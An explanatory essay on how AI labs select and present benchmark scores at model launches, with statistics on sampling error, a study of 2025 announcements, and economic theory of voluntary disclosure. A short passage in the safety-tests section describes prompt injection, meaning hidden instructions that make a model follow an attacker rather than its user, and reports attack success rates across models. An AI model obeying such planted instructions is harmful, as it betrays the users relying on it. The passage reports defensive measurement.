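# What AI labs' choice of benchmarks reveals about their strategy

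## What a lab publishes when it releases a model

When a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google releases a new AI model, it publishes the model's scores on several benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. The tasks may be exam questions, bugs to fix in a program, or office work such as updating customer records. Companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability are called frontier labs, and each largely decides for itself which scores to publish. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) counted 231 different benchmarks in one year's announcements from eleven developers.

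### How a score arises

A tester scores a model by giving it each task and applying a scoring rule to its answers. On a multiple-choice exam, the rule is an answer key. Coding benchmarks usually run hidden tests on the model's program. For reports and other long documents, a grader, often a second AI model, checks the text against a list of criteria. The score is usually the share of tasks passed, averaged over several trials because a model can answer the same question differently each time. A few benchmarks instead compare models head-to-head and give them ratings like those of chess players, so one table can list a score of 1,694 beside one of 62.1%.

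The tester also needs a harness, the software that runs the model through the test, including its prompts, tools, retries and limits. A score therefore measures the model and the harness together, and two labs that report the same benchmark may have used different harnesses.

Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions. Model A answers 150 correctly and scores 75%, while Model B answers 152 and scores 76%, a lead of two questions. The 200 questions are only a sample of those the benchmark's makers could have written, and a different 200 of the same kind would have given both models slightly different scores. This variation is called sampling error, and its size is usually estimated with the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For Model A, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200), or about 3 percentage points. The conventional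 95% range extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 69% to 81%, and Model B's score is well inside that range.

That calculation slightly understates the evidence for Model B's lead, because both models answered the same questions and a hard set would have lowered both scores. A better comparison uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. If Model B alone was right on 11 questions, Model A alone was right on 9, and they were both right or both wrong on the other 180, then the evidence that Model B is better is about as strong as the evidence that a coin is biased after it lands heads 11 times in 20 tosses.

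Some score gaps in real launches are solid and others are negligible. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model released in September 2026, covers Terminal-Bench-Science, a 70-task benchmark of scientific computing. The standard error was 3.5 to 4.5 points even after ten or more trials per task, because repetition adds little when a model tends to solve a task nearly always or nearly never. Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% and an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, scored 29.0%, a difference far too large to be explained by the choice of tasks. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 programming problems, Opus 5 beat Fable 5.1 by 89.5% to 89.1%, or about one problem. The summary table bolds the best score in each row whatever the margin and omits standard errors, which appear only in the text for some tests. Such omissions are common, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*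 (2026) notes that audits of widely used benchmarks found many with no reporting of statistical significance at all.

### From internal tests to a headline number

A lab tests a model many times before anyone outside sees it. During training, it saves successive versions, or snapshots, and runs benchmarks on them so that its engineers can see what is improving. Most of these results are never published. Baack and colleagues think it unlikely that the published benchmarks reflect the full set a lab runs internally, but outsiders cannot tell what fraction is missing because labs do not publish the full set.

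The fullest public account of a model is its system card (some labs call it a model card), the longer technical document that is published with the model and covers capability and safety tests. Fable 5.1's is more than 200 pages long. Its table of contents lists about 35 capability benchmarks, nearly all in the last of seven areas of testing. The other areas include cyberattack skills, resistance to misuse and the model's honesty. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) likewise gives much of its space to biological, chemical and cyber risks and to the chance that a model could speed up its own improvement.

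Regulators are one audience for these documents. Anthropic tests its models under a compliance framework it wrote for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Safety researchers and a few persistent outsiders also read the documents. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), one of a long series of public readings, remarks that much of a card has to be included in case something goes wrong but contains no surprises. Developers use the cards too, because labs explain their harnesses and cost per task there.

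The card reports roughly 35 capability benchmarks for Fable 5.1, but the summary table at the head of the chapter includes only 13 of them, in 14 rows because one test appears both with and without tools. Anthropic did not simply drop the bad results from this table. It omits FrontierCode, a test of whether a code change is fit to merge, on whose main set Fable 5.1 scored 50.9% against 53.5% for its predecessor, Fable 5. But it also omits FrontierSWE v2 and CursorBench, two coding tests on which Fable 5.1 came first, and it includes HealthBench Professional, on which Fable 5.1 scored slightly below Fable 5.

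The lab then publishes a release announcement, the public web post that launches the model. It usually centres on the launch table, which shows the model's benchmark scores beside those of rivals. The launch table can differ from the card's summary table in both the number and the order of its rows. For Fable 5.1, the card's table opens with SWE-bench Pro, a coding test on which the model gained 1.2 points over Fable 5. According to the software vendor Vellum, which went through the launch table in order, the announcement opened with Terminal-Bench-Science, on which the score had more than doubled.

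Announcements speak mainly to people who might pay. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* carries the subtitle "A new standard for professional work" and turns in its first paragraph to what the models cost businesses and developers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the new prices within its opening paragraphs and adds testimonials from engineers at customer companies. (Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model; Anthropic restricts Mythos, which has looser safeguards, to vetted users.)

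The general press reports only one or two of a new model's benchmark scores. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* highlighted SWE-bench Pro, on which Fable 5 scored 80.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 69.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 58.6%. Labs can help shape this coverage. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent its materials to the trade outlet VentureBeat and held a closed press briefing before GPT-6 Astra launched in September 2026, and it repeats the company's phrase "the world's best computer use model".

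Reporters do sometimes consult the system card. In *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, Franzen (2026) chose a figure from it as the most useful number for corporate engineering teams, the $6.72 average cost of a FrontierCode 2.0 task at one of the model's effort settings. Franzen also found a Claude model ahead on 13 of the 15 score lines in the launch comparison, and pointed out that Anthropic had chosen the tests and that several rows had no score for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The article appeared within an hour of the announcement, which suggests that the narrowing is due partly to the limited patience of editors and readers, as well as to the labs.

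Investors also react to headline benchmark scores. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, major US technology stocks temporarily lost over a trillion dollars in market value. Stanford HAI attributes this to the model's strong performance relative to costlier systems. The low cost of training therefore contributed to the fall, but it would not have alarmed investors without the strong scores.

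Independent evaluators outside the labs also run benchmarks and publish the results. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked it second on Artificial Analysis' own index, behind Claude Fable 5.2. Evaluators also have to make choices that affect the scores. Fable 5.1 refuses some tasks that touch on biology or hacking, so Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) used an older Claude model for those tasks. The score on one coding benchmark was 85.0% with this substitution and 79.0% when the refused tasks counted as failures.

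Outside tests also vary in how independent they are. METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities, tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before release under an unpaid agreement, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. Outside testing is still the best available check on a lab's reported scores, and Stanford HAI records cases in which models did worse in independent tests than their developers had reported.

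### Why the selection is in the lab's hands

Earlier benchmarks left less room for choice. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes two that changed the field. In 1987 the US defence research agency DARPA set a speech transcription test on which the most advanced AI systems failed to beat plain statistical methods, and the result helped make funding scarce for years. In 2012 a neural network won so clearly on ImageNet, an image classification test, that it set off the present boom. In both cases someone other than the contestants had picked the test, and the losers could not substitute another.

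For a long time researchers also compared models in peer-reviewed papers, where a referee can ask why an obvious comparison is missing. Baack and colleagues find that this work has largely moved to press releases and company blog posts, which now define the state of the art for both researchers and the public. Speed is probably a major reason. The main AI conferences usually publish papers five to six months after the submission deadline. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Fable 5.2 ten weeks later, on 9 November. A paper about Fable 5.1 submitted on launch day would have appeared months after Fable 5.2.

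No outside referee reviews a company post before it is published. The lab picks the benchmarks, the rival models to compare with its own, the effort setting at which its model runs and the order of the rows, all after seeing the results. Critics can object afterwards, but by then the launch-day articles are out. Even when every score in a table is accurate, the table can give readers a wrong idea of how two models compare.

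### What a choice of benchmarks might mean

People who study these selections tend to draw one of two conclusions, and often conflate them. One is that a lab reports tests of the abilities it wants its models to have. The other is that it reports whatever will make buyers believe what it wants them to. A lab's priorities can differ from the message it sends buyers. It might be working hard on scientific research but not report its scores because they are still poor, or it might publicize a medical score without any plan to serve hospitals.

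Baack and colleagues lean towards the view that labs choose benchmarks to persuade. They call the benchmarks in announcements "flexible narrative devices" that serve market positioning more than scientific comparison. But they also conclude that these benchmarks often reflect a lab's aspirations, which are close to its priorities, more than its models' real performance. They studied the announcements and not the meetings in which labs decided what to include, so they cannot determine a lab's motive in a given case.

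Evidence from outside the table helps. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model, prominently features tests of computer use, meaning how well the model operates ordinary software by mouse and keyboard. That alone would fit either conclusion. But OpenAI also updated the harness of Codex, its coding product, to make computer use faster, and a company is less likely to spend engineering time on appearances. A reported defeat is harder to interpret. Anthropic's launch table for Fable 5.2 included a business automation test on which Gemini 4 Carbon won by 53.9% to 51.4%. Anthropic may care enough about business automation to report the result anyway, or it may have included the loss because one narrow defeat among 15 lines does little harm and makes the other results look more honest.

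Both conclusions also have to compete with plainer explanations, which need no strategy at all:

- Cost. FrontierSWE v2 has 34 tasks with five trials each, and the strongest models often work for close to 20 hours on a task. A lab may skip such a test, or run it on one model only, because of the bill.
- Habit. A familiar test lets a lab compare a new model with its predecessors, and familiarity can outlast doubts about quality. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published evidence contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test of expert knowledge. Baack and colleagues found that over 60% of that year's mentions of the exam in announcements came afterwards.
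- Saturation. The best models may score so close together that a benchmark no longer tells them apart. A lab may also distrust a test because its answers have leaked into training data, which is known as contamination.
- Faulty tasks. Anthropic left out 34 of the 200 tasks in ProgramBench, where a model has to rebuild a program from its finished form, because the original programs themselves did too badly on the hidden tests. Stanford HAI cites a review that put the share of invalid questions in nine benchmarks at between 2% and 42%.
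- Customer requests. The direct evidence here is thin. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) lists price, data retention and safeguards as matters that customers had raised, and none of these is a benchmark. Still, a lab whose customers complain about price has an ordinary reason to publish cost per task.

Sometimes a score is missing because an outside evaluator decided not to run the test. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps part of its reasoning tests private, declined to run its verified evaluation of Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's data-retention rules would have exposed the private questions. A reader who saw only that the score was missing might have guessed that the model did badly.

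## Recording which benchmarks each lab reports

A single announcement shows which tests a lab picked, but not whether the choice was unusual. Leaving a mathematics exam out of a launch table is unusual if every rival reports the exam, but not if none do. Judging a lab's selection therefore requires a record of many releases by several labs, kept in a consistent format. Baack and colleagues published such a record for 2025, a dataset called Benchmarking-Cultures-25. Their method is worth copying, with a few changes.

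### How Baack and colleagues built their dataset

The researchers selected the eleven developers based on their performance in Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of anonymous models, and their inclusion in Stanford's AI Index. Seven are Western (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Allen Institute for AI) and four are Chinese (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai). For each of 139 model releases, the researchers read the main announcement and recorded by hand every benchmark it mentioned. Twenty-seven of the announcements mentioned none.

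Labs often write the same benchmark's name differently, so anyone counting benchmarks has to decide which names to treat as one. Baack and colleagues counted "HumanEval" and "HumanEval Pass@1" as one benchmark because the longer name only adds the scoring method. They kept the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition, separate. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, compiled a smaller list from five 2026 releases and merged the AIME editions. Merging the editions shows that labs keep returning to competition mathematics, but separate counts are needed to show how quickly they move to the newest edition. Either rule works, but counts made under different rules should not be compared.

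Baack and colleagues also sorted the benchmarks into 22 categories, based on what each benchmark's makers say it measures. One author did the sorting and the others reviewed it. Nobody repeated the sorting independently, so there is no figure for how often two people would have agreed. This makes the results by category less reliable than the counts of benchmarks and labs.

The study excludes system cards because it is about how labs advertise to the general public, so a test that a lab reports only in its system card looks the same in the dataset as one the lab never ran. The dataset also has no releases from other years, so it cannot show when a lab dropped a test for good. Each entry links a model to a benchmark and records the label the lab gave the test, but not the model's score.

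### Which benchmarks were popular

Baack and colleagues score a benchmark's popularity as √(builders × highlights), where "builders" is the number of organisations that reported it at least once and "highlights" is the number of releases that reported it. They use this score instead of a raw count of mentions, which would mostly reflect the habits of whichever lab releases the most models.

If only one lab reports a benchmark, and does so in 20 releases, the benchmark scores √(1 × 20), or about 4.5. A benchmark that eight labs report in a total of 12 releases scores √(8 × 12), or about 9.8, more than twice as much despite appearing in fewer releases. The formula reduces a prolific lab's influence but does not remove it. A benchmark that four labs report in a total of 24 releases also scores about 9.8, even if one lab accounts for 21 of them. To weight labs equally, a reader can calculate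 the share of each lab's releases that report the benchmark, then average those shares.

The table shows how some leading benchmarks rank by this score. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, made up about two thirds of the releases.

| Benchmark | Content | Overall | Western | Chinese | Closed | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
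| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 2 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming contests | 3 | 6 | 1 | 14 | 1 |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many subjects | 4 | 7 | 2 | 16 | 2 |
| MMMU | College questions with images | 6 | 2 | 30 | 2 | 11 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Bug fixes in real programs | 7 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 7 |

AIME 2025 was the most frequently reported benchmark overall, appearing in 46.8% of announcements. It did not lead any group in the table, but it ranked first because it was popular in all of them. The frequencies fall quickly, to 24.5% for the tenth most frequent benchmark and 16.0% for the fifteenth. These percentages seem to be out of 94 announcements, not 139, since 15 out of 94 is 16.0% and no whole number out of 139 rounds to that. Different sizes of the same model were probably merged before the analysis, which would explain the smaller total.

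The difference between Western and Chinese labs partly reflects the difference between closed and open models, because the Chinese labs released mostly open-weight models. LiveCodeBench and MMLU-Pro rank high in the Chinese and open-weight columns and lower in the Western and closed ones. Some differences also depend on what a model can do. MMMU requires image input, so a lab cannot report it for a text-only model, whatever its strategy.

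### The move to agent tests

During 2025, announcements shifted towards agent tests, in which a model completes a task over many steps, often with tools such as a browser or a command line. All 12 benchmarks that Baack and colleagues class as strategic planning came out that year, as did 7 of the 13 on tool use. Older subjects declined, with mathematics benchmarks in the dataset falling from 14 published in 2024 to 8 published in 2025, and coding benchmarks from 9 to 7. Part of that fall is due to timing, since a test published in December 2025 had almost no time to appear in an announcement that year. But new agent tests had equally little time and still increased, so the shift is probably real.

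The dataset is less reliable on how fast labs adopt a new test. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified on 13 August 2024, according to *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), a study of the SWE-bench leaderboards, but Baack and colleagues name it as by far the most adopted of the benchmarks published in 2025. Labs had over four months longer to adopt it than any test from 2025. Correcting the date barely changes the share of benchmarks published in 2025, which drops from 28.1% to 27.7%, but it replaces the main example of rapid adoption with the runner-up, Humanity's Last Exam.

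A narrower count extends to October 2026. *SLR-Eval* (2026), which introduces its own coding benchmark, surveys the public coding benchmarks that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI reported over the preceding twelve months, in system cards and model cards as well as announcements. It found 26 benchmarks in 39 releases of flagship and mid-tier models. The last column below shows the results of applying the popularity formula to the survey's figures.

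| Benchmark | Releases (of 39) | Labs (of 6) | Popularity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 34 | 6 | 14.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 20 | 6 | 11.0 |
| DeepSWE | 18 | 6 | 10.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 16 | 5 | 8.9 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 14 | 3 | 6.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 3 | 1 | 1.7 |

Terminal-Bench, in which a model carries out tasks at a command line, was not among the 15 most popular benchmarks of 2025. A year later, labs reported it for nearly every flagship release. LiveCodeBench was the third most popular benchmark in 2025, but only one lab reported it a year later. Part of this drop comes from the change of sample, since the later survey covers six labs and leaves out Alibaba, Mistral and Z.ai, which all reported LiveCodeBench in 2025. Even in 2025, the test ranked only 14th among closed models.

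### How scattered the choices are

Of the 231 benchmarks in the 2025 dataset, 146 (63.2%) were each reported by only one builder, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. The single-builder share was 70.3% within the Western group and 64.7% within the Chinese group. Both shares are higher than the combined one because a benchmark reported by one Western and one Chinese builder counts as single-builder within each group but not overall.

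Baack and colleagues think this scatter makes it seriously difficult to compare models, and they treat it as part of the evidence that labs choose benchmarks to tell a story. But a good deal of scatter would arise even if no lab did this. Some tests were too new for a second lab to have adopted them. Others suit only certain products, and the dataset includes chatbots as well as models that generate video or search documents.

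The published totals set limits on how much these two causes could explain. If we assume that every new or specialised test had only one user, which certainly overstates the effect, then removing all of those tests gives the lowest possible single-builder share among the remaining benchmarks.

| Benchmarks removed | Number left | Lowest possible single-builder share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 231 | 63% |
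| Those published in 2025 | 166 | 49% |
| Those for images, audio, video, document search or 3D space | 148 | 43% |
| Both groups | 108 | 21% |

The true shares must be higher, since the removed groups include Humanity's Last Exam and MMMU, which many labs reported. Newness and product type could still explain much of the variation between labs, but we can't tell how much from the totals alone.

In the later survey of coding tests, the type of product is nearly constant. All 39 releases are general-purpose models, and all 26 benchmarks concern programming. Even so, 14 of the 26 benchmarks were each reported by only one lab, and 8 appeared in only one release. Differences between products are therefore not the main reason labs report different benchmarks, at least in coding.

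Counting benchmarks makes the labs' reporting look more varied than it is. The 26 coding tests appear 173 times across the 39 releases, but the 14 tests that only one lab reports account for just 29 of those appearances, or 17%. The four most common tests account for 88, just over half. Most coding results in these documents therefore come from a test that at least one other lab also reports. The same is true outside coding to some extent. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) assembled scores on both SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond for 34 models from ten labs, mostly from the labs' own documents. Those scores allow a rough comparison if the labs ran the tests in similar ways.

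Tests that only one lab reports are often the interesting ones for studying strategy. Wang and colleagues wanted to check the quality of influential tests, so they kept only benchmarks cited in at least two of their five releases, reasoning that a test is important if several developers independently choose it. Applied to the 2025 dataset, a rule requiring two builders would discard 146 benchmarks and most of what distinguishes one lab from another. A single-lab test also means more when the lab keeps using it, since a test that appears once may simply have been new. SWE-bench Multimodal, whose bug reports include images, appears in eight releases in the later survey, all from the same lab, and that steady preference needs an explanation.

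### One benchmark under several labels

Labs also differ in what they say a test measures. LiveCodeBench's makers describe it as a test of coding ability, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, and DeepSeek and Z.ai also listed it under agent skills. xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Alibaba put it under instructions, "post-training" or "text". Baack and colleagues found similar inconsistencies for all the benchmarks in the dataset.

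The differing labels for LiveCodeBench are better evidence of storytelling than the scatter is, because labs described the same test, with fixed contents, differently from one announcement to the next. But some of the labels have ordinary explanations. Contest programming does take reasoning, so "reasoning" is a defensible label. "Text" probably only separates a model's text results from its image results, and "post-training" names a stage of development. xAI's label most resembles a sales pitch, since it presents a programming test as evidence of value for money. In a fair number of the 46.3% of announcements that did not call LiveCodeBench a coding test, the label was therefore just an ordinary way to organize a table.

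The change of use is subtler for GPQA Diamond. Its makers wrote it to help researchers study how people can supervise AI systems whose answers even experts struggle to check, but labs report it as a measure of scientific ability. About 90% of its questions are on chemistry and physics, yet it belongs to a group of tests presented as measures of general knowledge or reasoning. Baack and colleagues found at least one of the five most popular tests of this kind in 74.5% of announcements, and argue that labs use them to suggest that a model is approaching human-level intelligence and could replace human workers. Labs may well be suggesting this, but a test can provide evidence of something its makers did not intend to measure, and a model that answers difficult chemistry questions has shown some ability in chemistry.

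Their conclusion that benchmarks serve as "narrative devices" describes how labs present results better than it explains why labs pick particular tests. A lab that chooses tests to make an impression should tend to leave out those on which it scored poorly, but a dataset without scores cannot show whether that happened. Labs' models also have different strengths. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* uses each model's coding score to predict its score on GPQA Diamond. Google's models beat the prediction by 5.5 points on average, and Anthropic's fell 6.9 points short. If Anthropic features coding tests most prominently, it may be presenting its models both favorably and accurately.

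A benchmark used for promotion can still be useful. In interviews for *More than Marketing?* (2024), people who build and use AI models described benchmarks as a helpful first indicator of performance, and some said that bad results could end a model's development. This suggests that a lab's engineers and marketing staff can value the same test for different reasons.

### The missing safety tests

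Baack and colleagues report that none of the 231 benchmarks covers bias, potential harms or safety. One missing topic they mention is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document so that the model follows those instead of the user's.

At least one announcement from 2025 did include such a test. The safety section of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* has a chart, reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, that compares how often prompt injections succeed against several labs' models. The figures came from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. With a single attempt, a strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 12.5% against Google's Gemini 3 Pro. With 100 attempts, the rates were 63% and 92%. The chart's title does not name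 a benchmark, which may be why a search for named benchmarks missed it.

So "none" should be "almost none". The exception was a test on which Anthropic's model beat its rivals, and the result matters commercially to any business that lets a model read its email or browse the web.

Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all published safety results outside their announcements, so anyone who recorded only announcements would wrongly conclude that they had published none. One of Anthropic's system cards includes a section on political bias, the standard bias benchmark BBQ and several kinds of prompt-injection test. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which follows 56 benchmarks through recent commercial releases, finds that OpenAI reported BBQ with GPT-5 in August 2025. It also finds that xAI reported tests of flattery towards users and of knowledge that could help someone build weapons with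 Grok 4.1 that November.

### A template for a reader's own record

A spreadsheet with one row for each benchmark in each document is enough. A test that appears in both the announcement and the system card therefore gets two rows. A release with no benchmarks still gets a row, because publishing no scores is also a choice.

| Field | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Release | Lab, model, launch date, and whether the weights are open |
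| Document | Announcement or system card, with its edition and the date of reading |
| Benchmark | Exact name and subset, and the label the lab gives it |
| Version | Number or year of the edition, or "not stated" |
| Harness | Tools, effort setting, number of trials, and who ran the test |
| Comparison models | The new model's score and those of the others shown, including empty cells |
| First and last appearance | The lab's earliest and latest releases known to report the benchmark |

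The edition of the document matters because labs revise what they have published. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic changed the score on BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web, after a better check flagged 11 problems the model had solved in an unintended way. Anthropic blocked the leaked material and ran those problems again. The model still answered 8 of the 11 correctly, and its score went from 86.81% to 86.57%. If the record doesn't include the edition, a reader might take this small difference for a copying error or a different test.

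Benchmarks change too. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a repaired edition of the coding test, advises maintainers to number their versions because models expose new faults as they improve. A model's score can rise from one version to the next because someone corrected the questions. The survey in *SLR-Eval* merged all versions of each benchmark, which is reasonable for measuring popularity, but merging them in a record of scores would hide such changes.

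Marking the tests that a lab mentions in its opening lines also helps. In its opening lines, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* names Frontier-Bench and GDPval-AA as examples of coding and office-work evaluations on which the model leads. Anthropic concedes in the same sentence that Opus 5 is behind Anthropic's Mythos 5 on cybersecurity, and the record should include that too. Shared databases can supply many of the scores. One of them, *Evaluation Cards* (2026), held 101,955 results in June 2026. But a reader still has to check the announcement to see which results the lab put first.

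The last field, a benchmark's last appearance, takes the most patience and is the easiest to get wrong. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* lists MMLU, an older exam covering many subjects, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 17 February 2026. By August, *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no MMLU score for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic released other models in between, and each needs checking before February is entered as the last appearance. The benchmark's name also needs checking, because MMMLU, a translated edition of MMLU, differs from it by one letter. If one study counted them together and the other did not, MMLU may not have disappeared when it seems to have.

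## Judging what a missing score means

A good record can show that a lab left a benchmark out of a launch table, but not whether the omission is bad news about the model. Economists have studied a similar problem since around 1980 in the theory of voluntary disclosure, in which a seller knows more about a product than the buyers do and decides what to tell them. A lab is in roughly that position on launch day.

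### The unravelling argument

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the idea with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may keep quiet or make a vague claim, but can't lie, because anyone can count the apples after the sale. If the seller keeps quiet, a buyer can reason that the box is empty, since a seller with any apples would have earned more by saying so. By the same logic, "at least six" means exactly six, since a seller with seven apples would have claimed seven. A seller who expects buyers to think this way does best by stating the exact number.

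*Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford slides by Smith, shows the process in rounds. Suppose students' grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and only students with 3.8 or more report theirs to employers. An employer who sees no grade will expect the average of everyone else, 2.9. Every student between 2.9 and 3.8 then gains by reporting. Once they do, the silent students average 2.45, so those above 2.45 gain by reporting too. The average then falls to about 2.2, and the rounds continue until only a student with exactly 2.0 has no reason to report. Economists call this unravelling, because the students with the highest grades keep leaving the silent group.

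A lab can report or withhold each of its many scores, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analyzes a similar choice. A salesman has several pieces of data about a product and may reveal or conceal each one, but may not misreport any. Milgrom proves that if the buyer responds sensibly to every possible report, the salesman ends up revealing everything that matters to the purchase. The salesman could always reveal everything, so he won't conceal data if that would leave the buyer with a lower opinion of the product than full disclosure would. But a rational buyer's opinions are correct on average, so concealment can't raise them on average. Since it never lowers them either, it can't raise them in any single case.

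Labs leave most of the hundreds of existing benchmarks out of their launch tables, so the argument goes too far in implying that every missing score is as bad as a score can be. Some of its assumptions must fail for launch tables.

### Why silence persists

Grossman assumes that sellers tell the truth, which is a fair approximation for benchmark scores. Anyone with access to a released model can rerun a public benchmark, so inventing a score would be risky. A lab has more freedom in how it produces a true score. It can, for instance, privately test several variants of a model and publish only the best result.

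Grossman also assumes that disclosure is free. Adding a row to a table costs almost nothing, but running the test may be expensive. Smith covers a version of the theory, developed by Jovanovic and Verrecchia in the early 1980s, in which disclosure has a fixed cost c. A seller then discloses only if the product's quality is at least c above what buyers assume about silent sellers. The threshold T therefore satisfies T − c = E[x | x ≤ T], where the right-hand side is the average quality of sellers below the threshold. For the students, that average is (2 + T)/2, so T = 2 + 2c. If reporting costs the equivalent of 0.1 grade points, students below 2.2 stay silent and employers assume they have a 2.1. If it costs a full point, no student has a reason to report. A small cost can therefore explain only why weak sellers stay silent, but a large enough cost can explain why any seller does.

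For launch tables, the most doubtful assumption is that buyers know what information the seller has. In Grossman's model, buyers are sure that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom points out that the buyer in his model can in effect check the statement "I have reported everything I know". Readers of a launch table can't check whether a lab has reported everything, because labs don't publish a list of the tests they ran.

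Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers hold back information that would move the share price without affecting future earnings. One answer is that investors can't tell whether a silent manager has any information. In Smith's presentation, which draws on later work by Jung and Kwon, the manager has no information with probability p and can't prove it. Investors who hear nothing must then average over two groups, the uninformed managers, whose firms are ordinary, and the informed managers who are hiding bad news. The manager at the threshold is indifferent between the two choices, which gives

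T = [pμ + (1 − p)F(T)m(T)] / [p + (1 − p)F(T)]

where μ is the average quality of all firms, F(T) is the share of firms below the threshold, and m(T) is the average quality of that share.

For the students, the equation simplifies to T = 2 + 2√p/(1 + √p). Suppose that 20% of students have no grade average, perhaps because their schools don't calculate one. Then every student with an average below about 2.62 withholds it, and an employer who sees no grade should assume 2.62. A student with a 2.1 therefore gains about half a point by not reporting it. If 80% have no average, the threshold rises to about 2.94, just below the overall average of 3.0.

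So silence is still bad news in Dye's setting, but much milder than in Grossman's, and it gets milder as the seller becomes less likely to have the information. The threshold also stays below the overall average for every p below 1, so a seller who only wants to look good never hides an above-average result. When a lab does leave one out, the cause is probably something else, such as cost, space or habit.

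### When there is room for only some results

Even a lab with nothing to hide can't put every score in a launch table. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman presents the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the weakest one shown. This is far less harsh than assuming a missing score is the worst possible, and more realistic for a table of a dozen rows.

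Such a selection does not necessarily leave the buyer worse informed. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares an exam in which the examiner picks the questions at random with one in which the candidate chooses from a larger set. In the French competition for teaching posts, for example, candidates draw two subjects and present the one they prefer. The paper shows that the candidate's choice can make the exam either more or less informative, depending on how luck affects performance.

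Suppose a model's scores, adjusted for the difficulty of each test, vary around its true ability with a standard deviation of 5 points. If they follow a normal distribution, the best of ten scores will be 7.7 points too high on average. But the best score has a standard deviation of only 2.9 points, because ten scores nearly always include a good one but rarely an extraordinary one. A reader who knows that the lab ran ten tests can therefore subtract 7.7 points from the best score and get a better estimate than a single random test would give. If extraordinary scores are more common, as under an exponential distribution, the best of ten has a standard deviation of 6.2 points and is less informative than a random score.

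All this depends on the reader knowing how many tests the lab ran. The correction is 7.7 points for the best of ten but 2.8 for the best of two. Di Tillio and colleagues also assume that the questions are expected to be equally hard, which isn't true of benchmarks. In practice, selection probably makes launch tables less informative, mainly because readers can't tell how selective the lab was.

### Whether readers notice

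Unravelling also depends on buyers noticing what is missing and drawing the right conclusion. Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014), in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, study a monopolist with two groups of consumers, one aware of a possible problem with the product and one unaware. The larger the unaware group, the less likely the firm is to disclose. Readers who have never heard of a benchmark won't notice that its score is missing, and a record of what other labs report can help them spot the omission.

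People are often too trusting even when they know that someone is withholding information. In an experiment in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), one participant had private information and could choose whether to share it with another. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were right on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they had repeated feedback on their guesses about the information. *Persuasion Bias in Science*, an experiment based on an earlier version of Di Tillio and colleagues' theory, found a similar asymmetry. Participants playing researchers manipulated their samples much as the theory predicted, but those evaluating the research departed from it.

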